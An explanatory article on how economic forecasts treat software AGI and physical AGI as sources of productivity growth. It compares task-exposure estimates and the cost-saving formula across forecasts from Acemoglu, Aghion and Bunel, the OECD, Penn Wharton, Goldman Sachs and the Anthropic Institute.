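# Software AGI and physical AGI as separate sources of productivity growth in economic forecasts

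## What software AGI and physical AGI mean, and how each enters a growth forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match a skilled person across most kinds of work, unlike earlier systems, which handled one narrow task. Economists, banks, consultancies and AI researchers have forecast how such systems, and the weaker ones that come before them, will affect economic growth. Their forecasts range from a few hundredths of a percentage point of extra growth each year to a yearly doubling of output. Much of this spread depends on whether forecasters count only AI that works through a computer or also include machines that can lift, drive, weld and clean.

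Software AGI is AI that can do, at competitive cost, the work a skilled person does through a computer. Physical AGI is AI joined to robots or vehicles that can do most manual work at competitive cost. Neither label is standard, and forecasters variously write about cognitive and physical tasks, remote work, or agents and robots. Both definitions include cost because few employers would use a robot that stacks shelves for five times a worker's wage. The two also spread differently. Once a program works, its owner can run another copy on any spare computer, though building more computers takes money and time. To expand physical AGI, someone has to build and install each additional robot.

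### Four hard cases

Many jobs combine software and physical work. A radiologist spends much of the day at a screen, reading scans and dictating reports, and software AGI could by definition do that part. Some radiologists also guide needles into patients to take tissue samples, which is physical work. Although most of the job is software work, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, a report from the research institute of the consultancy McKinsey, note that the number of radiologists in the US grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI advanced rapidly. The Mayo Clinic has enlarged its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models to support image analysis. Each of those models does only part of the work, so their record is weak evidence about the effects of a system that could do all of the screen work.

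Nursing is more evenly divided between work that software can do and physical work. Software can draft notes, check doses and answer patients' messages, but it cannot turn a patient over in bed. Researchers therefore disagree about how to classify the job. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, divide US occupations into a cognitive group, whose work AI may directly affect, and all others. They put healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, in the cognitive group. Yet to illustrate how hard it is for a software engineer to leave that group, they use electrician and nurse as examples of the new job. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, judged that only 5 percent of workers in the same healthcare practitioner category could work from home.

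A driverless lorry runs on software, but it belongs on the physical side because moving freight requires a physical vehicle. Yee and colleagues also put it there, counting autonomous vehicles as robots. It still falls well short of physical AGI, since it does one manual job and leaves the loading, strapping down and roadside repairs to people. Output can therefore rise through physical automation long before physical AGI exists. Physical automation can also spread quickly where the equipment is already in place. If a haulier already owns lorries with the right sensors and electronic controls, a software update could automate the whole fleet overnight.

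The chemist who needs a laboratory is the hardest of the four to classify. Software AGI could read the literature, choose a compound, plan the synthesis and interpret the results. A person or robot still has to run the reaction, which may take a week no matter who planned it. A technician could follow the software's instructions, but the lab work would then be a bottleneck, meaning a task or input that stays scarce and so limits total output. Korinek and colleagues place scientists in the cognitive group, but they also assume that physical tasks hold back research. Partly for that reason, they find that faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in all their scenarios. Dingel and Neiman get different results from their two methods. Their survey-based method classifies 54 percent of scientists as able to work from home, while their own judgement of each occupation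 puts the share at 36 percent.

### Whether AGI needs a body

Published definitions of AGI disagree on the same point. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth theory, use the term for the ability to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. They treat robotics as a slower development that extends AI to physical labour. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a practical exam that gives the machine roughly what a remote worker would have, a computer without a webcam. The machine passes if it does the assigned work as well as a skilled human, so the exam is very nearly a test for software AGI. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, measures AGI as a set of capabilities that includes auditory processing and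 long-term memory storage. A program can have both of these capabilities without a physical body.

Other definitions of AGI also cover physical work. Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as making all economically valuable work feasible with compute (computing power). That includes work such as bricklaying, so this definition requires robots. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a briefing from the think tank Third Way, notes that some people consider embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through a machine, a prerequisite for AGI. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* avoids this disagreement by naming both AI for cognitive tasks and AI with advanced robots for physical tasks.

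OpenAI's definition is harder to classify. The blog post *Google Just Rewrote the Rules for AGI* gives it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Whether software alone could qualify depends on how much of the economy's work is done on a computer. That share is well under half in some of the counts below, which would rule out software alone, and near two thirds in others.

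The definition of AGI affects how soon we should expect the outcomes in a forecast. Restrepo concludes that, as computing power expands, growth in output comes to follow growth in compute and labour's share of income falls towards zero. This conclusion assumes that machines do every kind of work essential to growth, including physical work. A reader who took "AGI" here to mean software AGI would expect these outcomes too early, perhaps by a little and perhaps by decades.

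### Productivity, capital and the two kinds of gain

Forecasters mostly state their results as changes in productivity. Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a primer from the research organisation RAND, treats labour productivity growth as the sum of three parts: better labour quality, capital deepening (more equipment per worker) and growth in total factor productivity (TFP). In a bakery, labour quality improves when training helps the bakers make more loaves an hour. Buying a second oven is capital deepening, and it raises output per hour. TFP rises when someone finds a better order for the same jobs, so the same bakers and ovens make more bread. TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and economists usually read it as the best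 available sign of technical progress.

The contribution of capital deepening to labour productivity growth is roughly capital's share of income times the growth in capital per hour. With a capital share of 0.4, a 5 percent rise in capital per hour adds 2 percentage points to labour productivity growth that year. Sytsma compares the US economy of the 2010s with the period since 2023 and finds that the contribution of capital deepening rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, a larger increase than in the contribution of either labour quality or TFP. Firms were buying chips and building data centres. Such a surge can mislead, because the extra growth will end if the buying slows before the new equipment changes how people work.

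Software AGI and physical AGI both enter a growth forecast through capital and through TFP. Robots and the servers that run language models are both equipment, and the TFP gain is whatever the firm saves after paying for them. Cheap automation also makes it worthwhile to install more machines, so output usually rises by more than TFP does. In the middle of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, TFP in 2030 is about 3 percent above its path without AI, while GDP is 8.3 percent above, and added capital accounts for the difference. A TFP forecast and a GDP forecast can therefore differ widely even when they describe the same event.

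A gain in the level of output also differs from a gain in its growth rate. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year and AI makes it 3 percent more productive over ten years. Growth rises to about 2.3 percent for the decade and then returns to 2 percent, but output stays 3 percent above its old path. If AI instead raises growth from 2 to 2.3 percent permanently, output is about the same after ten years, but after fifty it is 16 percent above the old path and the gap is still growing. A forecast that AI will add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth until 2035 is compatible with either case.

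Most of the gains that forecasters attribute to software are one-time increases in the level of productivity, as when a firm automates its invoicing. Even faster research works slowly in Korinek and colleagues' model, because new ideas get harder to find as the stock of them grows. An economy 5 percent larger can pay for 5 percent more research, which raises TFP growth from 1.00 to about 1.05 percent a year. In the long run the extra growth fades, leaving TFP at a higher level. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and that their figure is probably a lower bound.

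Machines that build machines are a clearer route to permanently faster growth. Trammell and Korinek show why with a simple case in which machines can fully replace workers:

Output = A × K + B × L

K is the stock of machines, L is labour, and B is the output of each unit of labour. A is the output of each machine, which can be read as the number of new machines it can build in a year. If people save a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the machine stock grows at roughly s × A − d once it is very large relative to labour. With invented values of 0.5 for s, 0.4 for A and 0.05 for d, it grows by a steady 15 percent a year without any new invention. If A keeps rising, growth accelerates. This result requires machines that can mine the ore, assemble the parts and replace the bearings without human labour, so it applies mainly to physical AGI. Trammell and Korinek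 are less sure about the effect of automating research alone, which might speed growth up or leave it within bounds.

### The cost-saving formula

Many of the smaller forecasts come from one line of arithmetic. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, concerns an economy that uses its resources efficiently. If the cost of one activity falls a little, economy-wide TFP rises by the size of that fall times the activity's share of total spending. Korinek and colleagues trace its use in AI forecasting to the economist Daron Acemoglu. Applied to AI, it becomes:

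TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × diffusion share × saving on each task

The diffusion share is the fraction of the work AI could do that people actually do with AI. The formula applies whether AI helps a worker or replaces them, because only the fall in cost matters. It does not cover who receives the money.

Invented numbers show how it runs. Let labour earn 60 percent of income, and let software be able to help with tasks that make up 30 percent of the wage bill. Then 18 percent of all spending is within its reach. If firms use it for 30 percent of that work, it touches 5.4 percent of spending, and a saving of 30 percent on that slice comes to 1.6 percent:

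0.6 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0162

For robots, keep the labour share and the saving as they are. Let the machines be able to do 20 percent of tasks, and let firms have installed them for only 5 percent of that work:

0.6 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0018

The gain from robots is about 0.2 percent, a ninth of the gain from software. Most of the gap comes from the assumption about how many robots firms will have bought and installed by the end of the forecast. Raising the diffusion share from 5 to 30 percent would increase the gain from robots to 1.1 percent. The smaller share of tasks is a minor cause, since raising it from 20 to 30 percent would increase the gain only to 0.27 percent. A forecaster who made the same pessimistic assumption about software adoption would get a gain nearly as small as the one for robots.

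Diffusion is still low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and that people use it in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. They take the 10 percent figure from US Census Bureau surveys of firms. With the smallest savings they consider, the formula gives a TFP gain of about a quarter of one percent so far. For 2030, they assume diffusion of 20, 40 or 60 percent, depending on the scenario.

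The formula is a good approximation for small changes and gets worse as they grow. With the values of Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario (30 percent of tasks, 40 percent diffusion and a saving of 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent), it gives 3.2 percent, and the full model gives 2.9. The difference would widen with bigger savings, because the result then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The formula also has no term for new products, faster research or robots that build robots. It measures a change of level, so a forecaster who relies on it alone rules out explosive growth, whatever numbers they choose. Forecasters usually leave out robots as well. Korinek and colleagues leave advances in robotics out of their model, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

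### How much work is on each side

The share of tasks affected is the only input forecasters can look up, and the answers they find differ widely. Korinek and colleagues sort whole occupations, and Yee and colleagues divide hours of work. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman asked which jobs people could do entirely from home. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a database of what US occupations involve, and rated whether a large language model could at least halve the time each takes with no loss of quality.

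| Source | What it counts | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Employment in cognitive occupations, 2025 | 62.4% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people could do entirely from home | 37% of jobs, 46% of wages |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks a language model could speed up by half | 15% alone, 47–56% with added software |
| Yee and colleagues | Hours of work needing no physical capabilities | 65% (physical: 35%) |
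| Yee and colleagues | Hours that existing technology could automate | 44% by agents, 13% by robots |

Physical presence explains most of the gap between 62.4 and 37 percent. Dingel and Neiman excluded occupations whose O\*NET survey answers rule out working from home, for instance because the work is outdoors every day or because operating vehicles or equipment is very important to it. Very few of the remaining jobs fall outside the cognitive group. The share of jobs that can be done from home is 3 percent in transport and zero in construction, and personal care, at 26 percent, is the only manual or service category above 6 percent. The gap of about 25 points therefore consists nearly entirely of people in cognitive occupations who have to be at their workplace, including 95 percent of healthcare practitioners and 72 percent of sales workers. Shop assistants, for example, are in a cognitive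 occupation on the Anthropic paper's list, and most of their conversation with customers needs no physical capability, but they have to be in the shop to have it.

The share of jobs that can be done from home is a fair proxy for what software AGI could take over, because those jobs are already done through a computer or a telephone. The 37 percent is an upper bound on home working, as Dingel and Neiman point out. It includes 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers, and reclassifying them as unable to work from home lowers it by about six points. When Dingel and Neiman instead judged each occupation themselves, they got 32 percent of jobs. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, which used the language model GPT-4o to classify tasks instead of jobs, gives an estimate of about 34 percent. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026)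 measures what employers offer by counting how many of nearly 600 million job adverts allow at least one remote day a week.

In a growth forecast, an all-or-nothing test of jobs leaves out the screen time in jobs that fail it, such as the hour a nurse spends keeping records. Counting hours instead of whole jobs includes this time, which is one reason Yee and colleagues reach 65 percent. But "nonphysical" is a broader category than "remote". About a third of the nonphysical hours draw on social and emotional skills, such as a teacher's ability to read a pupil's face, and many of those hours are spent in a room with other people.

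In the McKinsey report, "agents" and "robots" mean any technology, AI or otherwise, that automates nonphysical and physical work respectively. The estimate includes machines that have worked only in a laboratory. Agents could automate about two thirds of nonphysical hours and robots a little over a third of physical ones, which together make 57 percent of all hours. That total uses the more cautious of two sets of expert estimates. The other set gives 65 percent, which is only by coincidence the same as the share of hours that are nonphysical. Yee and colleagues describe these figures as technical potential and expect that adoption may take decades.

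Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if the model halves the time it takes, even though a person may still do the other half. The share of tasks exposed was 15 percent with a chat window alone, but 47 percent (by human raters) or 56 percent (by GPT-4) after allowing for software that developers could build around the model. The raters were judging the models of early 2023, so the 15 percent is long out of date. The count also gives tasks equal weight, however many hours they fill. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues call curious and connect with not weighting tasks by importance. The later version of *GPTs are GPTs* in the journal *Science* reports that just over 46 percent of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected with added software. This share of jobs is easy to confuse with the 47 percent of tasks.

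Exposure of this kind is low but not zero in manual work. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, which uses the later ratings, estimates it at about 14 percent in production occupations, 9 percent in construction and under 3 percent in cleaning and grounds maintenance. Only about 1 percent of jobs are completely exposed.

The cost-saving formula weights each task by what employers pay for it, so it needs a share of wages. The estimates are closer together when measured this way. Jobs that people could do from home account for 46 percent of US wages by Dingel and Neiman's main method and 42 percent by their own judgement. Yee and colleagues put the nonphysical activities best suited to automation at about 40 percent of wages, and Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that 40 percent of labour income is potentially exposed. Some of the agreement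 is coincidence, since one estimate counts whole jobs, another hours and another tasks. It still suggests that 40 to 46 percent is a better starting point for present-day software than 62.4 percent, and that the share could be higher for a software AGI that could also handle screen-based work requiring tact.

The 62.4 percent is a share of employment, which Korinek and colleagues can use as a share of wages because all workers in their model start on the same pay. They treat it as the most that AI could ever affect. A forecaster who let AI reach that limit would be assuming that software could do the bedside half of nursing. Weighting jobs by pay lowers the physical share relative to the software share, because the jobs that Yee and colleagues think robots could mostly do, such as driving and operating machines, pay about $42,000 a year, against $70,000 for those that agents could mostly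 do.

These differences in task share affect the forecast TFP gain less than differences in diffusion do. With 30 percent diffusion and a 30 percent saving, a task share of 40 percent gives a TFP gain of 2.2 percent, and a share of 62.4 percent gives 3.4 percent. Cutting diffusion to 5 percent divides either gain by six.

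## Forecasts that count only software and find modest gains

Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Ten of them lie between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points. Some of these ten are for total factor productivity and others are for labour productivity, which usually rises about one and a half times as much.

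### Acemoglu's four factors

The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a 2024 Nobel laureate. He released *The simple macroeconomics of AI* as a working paper in 2024 and published it in a journal the following year. He applies the cost-saving formula to a ten-year period:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP ends up 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of a little under 0.07 percentage points a year.

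The 0.20 is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI. Acemoglu took it from the early 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which do not cover robots.

The 0.23 is the share of exposed tasks that firms would find profitable to automate, so it serves as the diffusion share. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision (software that interprets images), in which Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at the costs of the time, US firms would gain from automating only 23 percent of the tasks such software could do. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.23 gives the 4.6 percent of tasks that Acemoglu expects AI to affect within the decade. The 23 percent is the weakest of his inputs, because a firm can rent one language model for hundreds of different tasks, while vision systems often need separate cameras and training data for each task.

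Acemoglu estimated the saving on each task by averaging the results of two experiments. Customer service workers with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive in the first month, and analysts using ChatGPT became 40 percent more productive, for an average of 27 percent. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 percent, because its task was too narrow.

The last factor is labour's share of income, adjusted for exposure to AI. Acemoglu's first draft used 0.57, which gives the total of 0.71 percent that some later papers still cite. In an article for Fortune (2024), he combined the last two factors into a single saving of about 14 percent (0.27 × 0.535). That figure matches the customer service result only by coincidence.

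Acemoglu thinks even a ten-year gain of 0.66 percent may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear instructions and checkable results. He expects smaller savings on the many other tasks that depend on context, which lowers his estimate to less than 0.53 percent.

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate since. In June 2026, he expected TFP to rise about 0.55 percent over a decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1 to 1.5 percent higher (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). In October, he called AI "potentially very important and transformative" in a debate with Gans (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). He also suspected that current models were brittle and would fail more often as people demanded more of them.

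### The same formula with larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula and get ten times his result, 6.8 percent over ten years or 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two groups of inputs side by side. Changing them one at a time shows where the difference arises:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the change |
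|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of that work profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The exposure figure matters most. Aghion and Bunel took their figure, 60 percent, from a study that rated the abilities each job requires rather than the tasks it involves. They acknowledge it is a share of tasks and assume the share of GDP is similar. Their figure is higher than other researchers' counts, which put work within software's reach at 40 to 46 percent of wages.

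Aghion and Bunel make a stronger case for their second change. Using 23 percent for the whole decade assumes that AI doesn't get cheaper. They took their alternative estimates from curves that Svanberg and colleagues had plotted for falling costs. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate about half of the exposed tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years. If costs halved every year, about 80 percent would be.

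To estimate the cost saving, they restored the experiment with programmers to the average and used the later results from customer service, where the gain had grown from 14 percent to about 25 percent after a few months. The three experiments then average about 40 percent. Like Acemoglu, however, they treat a gain in output per worker as an equal saving in cost. An analyst who writes 40 percent more reports for the same pay lowers the cost of each report by only 29 percent. With that correction, and with 43 percent of GDP exposed instead of 60, their formula gives about 0.35 percentage points a year, which is half their published figure and five times Acemoglu's.

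Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 to 1.24 points from the formula, depending on which studies a forecaster trusts. They base a second estimate on history. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points when electricity spread through Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points when computers and the internet spread through the US from the mid-1990s. If AI matches these gains, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year until firms have finished adopting it. Computers are the closer precedent for software AGI, because electricity did physical work by driving motors and assembly lines.

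### The OECD, Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), economists at the OECD, build their estimate up from separate industries. They put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year in the US, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) summarises the inputs roughly as 30 percent of tasks exposed, 20 percent of those automated and a 30 percent saving on each, which makes 0.18 points a year. The published range is higher partly because industries buy from one another, so cheaper accounting, for example, lowers a bakery's costs. However, industries with small gains may grow as a share of the economy and pull the average down.

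The same economists have since raised the estimate. In *奇跡か伝説か?*, the economics blog himaginary (2025) quotes the abstract of a version that estimates 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) covers 65 US industries and again finds gains of up to 0.9 points, with the smallest in manual work. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* reports 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth in the US and UK. The range is 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have smaller finance and computing sectors and where the forecasters expect slower adoption.

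The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, combines Acemoglu's method with an explicit adoption path. It assumes that 40 percent of GDP is exposed to AI, twice his figure, and keeps his estimate that firms will profitably automate 23 percent of that. The saving on each automated task starts at about 25 percent and grows to 40 percent over the coming decades. The group estimates that AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The 2075 figure equals the product of the exposed share, the automated share and the eventual saving (0.40 × 0.23 × 0.40). The group expects AI to add the most to annual growth in 2032, at 0.2 percentage points.

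Goldman Sachs has the highest of the five estimates, and people often quote it without its conditions. In March 2023, its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years of widespread adoption, whenever that period begins. According to Cunningham, they reviewed work activities in more than 900 occupations and judged that AI could handle 13 of 39 types, up to level 4 on a 7-point difficulty scale. They excluded outdoor and physical jobs. They estimated that AI would replace 7 percent of US workers, help 63 percent, and not affect the other 30 percent.

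A later article from Goldman Sachs keeps the 1.5-point estimate but forecasts that AI will add only 0.4 points to US GDP growth by 2034. Briggs and Kodnani explain that their ordinary growth forecasts already include some technical progress, so adding the whole AI gain would count part of it twice. Underlying productivity growth has also been slowing. They expect a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027.

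| Forecast | Added growth, points a year | Robots | AI progress after the forecast date | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 (TFP) | Left out | None, in ability or price | 23% of exposed tasks in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 (TFP); 0.8–1.3 from history | No separate term | Computing gets 22% cheaper a year | 50% of exposed tasks in 10 years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024–2026 | 0.25–0.6, later up to 0.9 (TFP) | Not in the task ratings | Saving stays near 30%; some scenarios add better software | Slow, medium or fast over 10 years |
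| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 to 2035 (TFP) | Left out | Saving rises from 25% to 40% | 40–50% of workers after 10 years, then slower gains to 2075 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 and later | 1.5 (labour productivity); 0.4 (US GDP growth by 2034) | Excludes outdoor and physical jobs | Fixed limit on task difficulty | 10 years of wide adoption, speeding up in the late 2020s |

### Why these forecasters expect small gains

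All five forecasts start from tools that researchers have tested with people at work. This grounds them in evidence, but that evidence may already overstate AI's benefits, since experimenters choose tasks with a clear result. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that most work in the economy is less well defined.

The forecasters also assume that firms automate only when it is profitable. Suppose an insurer could cut the cost of handling a claim by 10 percent but would first have to rebuild its records system. It may reasonably wait. If it goes ahead and spends most of the saving on the new system, extensive automation will raise productivity very little. Acemoglu therefore sees no contradiction between widespread use of AI and a small productivity gain.

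Past technologies took decades to raise productivity. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, in which one long rotating shaft drove every machine. Aghion and Bunel write that the gains came only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention, when small motors let factory owners place each machine where it best suited the work. Goldman Sachs finds that the gains from electric motors and personal computers showed up in national statistics only after about half of the affected businesses had adopted them.

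When to expect gains from AI depends on the starting date chosen. Aghion and Bunel date modern AI from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so a thirty-year delay puts the gains in the mid-2020s. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would put them in the 2050s. Bontadini and colleagues give another reason to expect a shorter wait. Building steam engines took about a century to reach 4 percent of British GDP, whereas software is already about that large in some economies, so improvements in software affect the whole economy sooner. They estimate AI's contribution from investment data instead of tasks and still find modest gains of up to 1 percentage point of yearly labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 in Europe.

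Leaving out robots also limits how large the answer can be. Jobs that people could do from home earn about 46 percent of US wages. If software halved the cost of all that work, and every firm used it within ten years, the formula would give:

0.6 × 0.46 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.138

That is about 1.3 points a year, assuming complete adoption. If the software did the work for a tenth of the present cost, the gain would be 25 percent, or 2.2 points a year. A forecaster who expects much more from software has to assume gains from sources the formula leaves out, such as new products or faster research.

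### Do these forecasts assume that AI stops improving?

Some of these forecasts in effect assume that AI's abilities stay fixed. Acemoglu's ten-year figure combines a 2023 judgement of what language models could do, the cost of vision systems at the time and the performance of early chatbots. Economists at the International Monetary Fund used the same three inputs (19.9, 23 and 27 percent) in an April 2025 forecast for Europe, which Cunningham also lists, but they looked only five years ahead because the method misses larger changes later. Aghion and Bunel allow for AI getting cheaper, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model allows for AI saving more on each task. But both mostly model AI getting better at a list of tasks that hardly grows, and none of the five forecasts describes software AGI.

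The argument for counting only measured savings is that nobody can measure the savings from a system that does not exist yet. A forecaster who adds future progress has to assume how fast it will come, and that assumption can decide the result. National statistics also give some support to caution. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far. It suggests that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The economist Alex Imas read the data differently in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, and saw signs of AI in a large upward revision.

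Still, using a 2023 saving for 2034 is also a guess about progress, because it assumes the saving won't grow. That guess already looks too low. On the smallest savings that Korinek and colleagues consider, AI had raised TFP by about a quarter of one percent by mid-2026, more than a third of what Acemoglu allowed for the whole decade. Even their modest scenario, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly GDP growth by 2030, reaches Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain in six years. These figures come from the same kind of formula as Acemoglu's, so they show how newer inputs change the result but cannot confirm it.

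Evidence from actual use raises the estimate further. The blogger adhikars11 (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's figure with Anthropic's estimate from people's conversations with its model Claude. In the same framework, Anthropic's data give 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The sample is favourable because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with, and Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells Claude. Still, even a quarter of the lower figure would be more than twice Acemoglu's.

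Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. His low estimate therefore depends partly on how fast he expects AI to progress, and a reader who expects software AGI within ten years has no reason to adopt that estimate.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because better technology takes time to raise output. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. If the US economy would otherwise grow by about 2 percent a year, AI would add 2 to 3 points, more than in any forecast in the table.

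## Forecasts in which software alone transforms growth

Some forecasters think software could raise growth far above 4 or 5 percent a year even if robots barely improve. Korinek and colleagues show how this could happen by putting much larger inputs than Acemoglu's into the cost-saving formula and adding the investment that automation attracts. Epoch AI asks what would happen if software did every task a person can do from home. The forecasts of the fastest growth depend on research, because software that improves software could speed up its own progress.

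### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues model the US economy up to the start of 2030. In their model, AI takes over or speeds up tasks only in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office jobs. People who lose a cognitive job have trouble getting hired in other occupations, so fast automation causes unemployment.

Five inputs describe AI in each scenario. Three come from the cost-saving formula: the share of tasks AI affects, the diffusion share and the saving on each task. The other two are the share of its work that AI does without a person and the number of new tasks for people for each task automated. These two have little effect on TFP, but they largely determine how much income moves from workers to the owners of machines.

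| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on each task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

All of these values are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They took the range of affected tasks from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and based the starting values for savings on field trials and the experience of leading firms. Anthropic's estimate from conversations with Claude is much higher, at roughly a fivefold gain in productivity, compared with the gain of 2.2 times by 2030 that the extreme scenario assumes.

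Half of all tasks amounts to 80 percent of cognitive work, so AI in the extreme scenario comes close to software AGI. The economy in that scenario uses it for 60 percent of what it can do.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, above the path without AI | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock, above that path | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
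| GDP, above that path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, against that path | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

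The modest scenario is close to the forecasts by Acemoglu and the OECD economists, and the substantial one resembles Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 percentage points a year. Even the substantial scenario ends with GDP growing faster than the 4.7 percent recorded in the US in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. If the extreme scenario's growth rate lasted, income per person would double about every five years, compared with every 35 years over the past century. The three paths barely differ before the end of 2027, so data from the next year may not show which one the economy is on.

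In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 who answered every question about 2030. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Respondents expected more capable AI than that scenario assumes, but also expected people to stay involved in more of the work. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 percent expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

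### From 14 percent more productivity to 32 percent more GDP

In the extreme scenario, the cost-saving formula gives a TFP gain of about 14 percent:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144

The numbers are labour's share of income, the share of tasks affected, the diffusion share and the cost saving on each task. The saving is expressed in logarithms, so 0.8 means a 55 percent fall in cost. The full model gives 13.4 percent, slightly less than the formula, because the economy spends a smaller share of its income on AI's work as that work gets cheaper.

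This gain is about 22 times Acemoglu's ten-year estimate. The share of tasks, the diffusion share and the saving are each about two and a half to three times his, so no single one accounts for the gap. Cutting diffusion from 60 to 20 percent would still leave a TFP gain of nearly 5 percent. Lowering the share of tasks from 50 to 43 percent, closer to counts of the work within reach of present-day software, would leave a gain of 12 percent.

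Most of the difference between a good decade and an unprecedented boom comes from how quickly the gain arrives. Halving the cost of all the work that people could do from home would raise TFP by about as much as the extreme scenario does, but if adoption took a decade, it would add only 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In the extreme scenario, nearly all of the gain arrives in the three and a half years after mid-2026.

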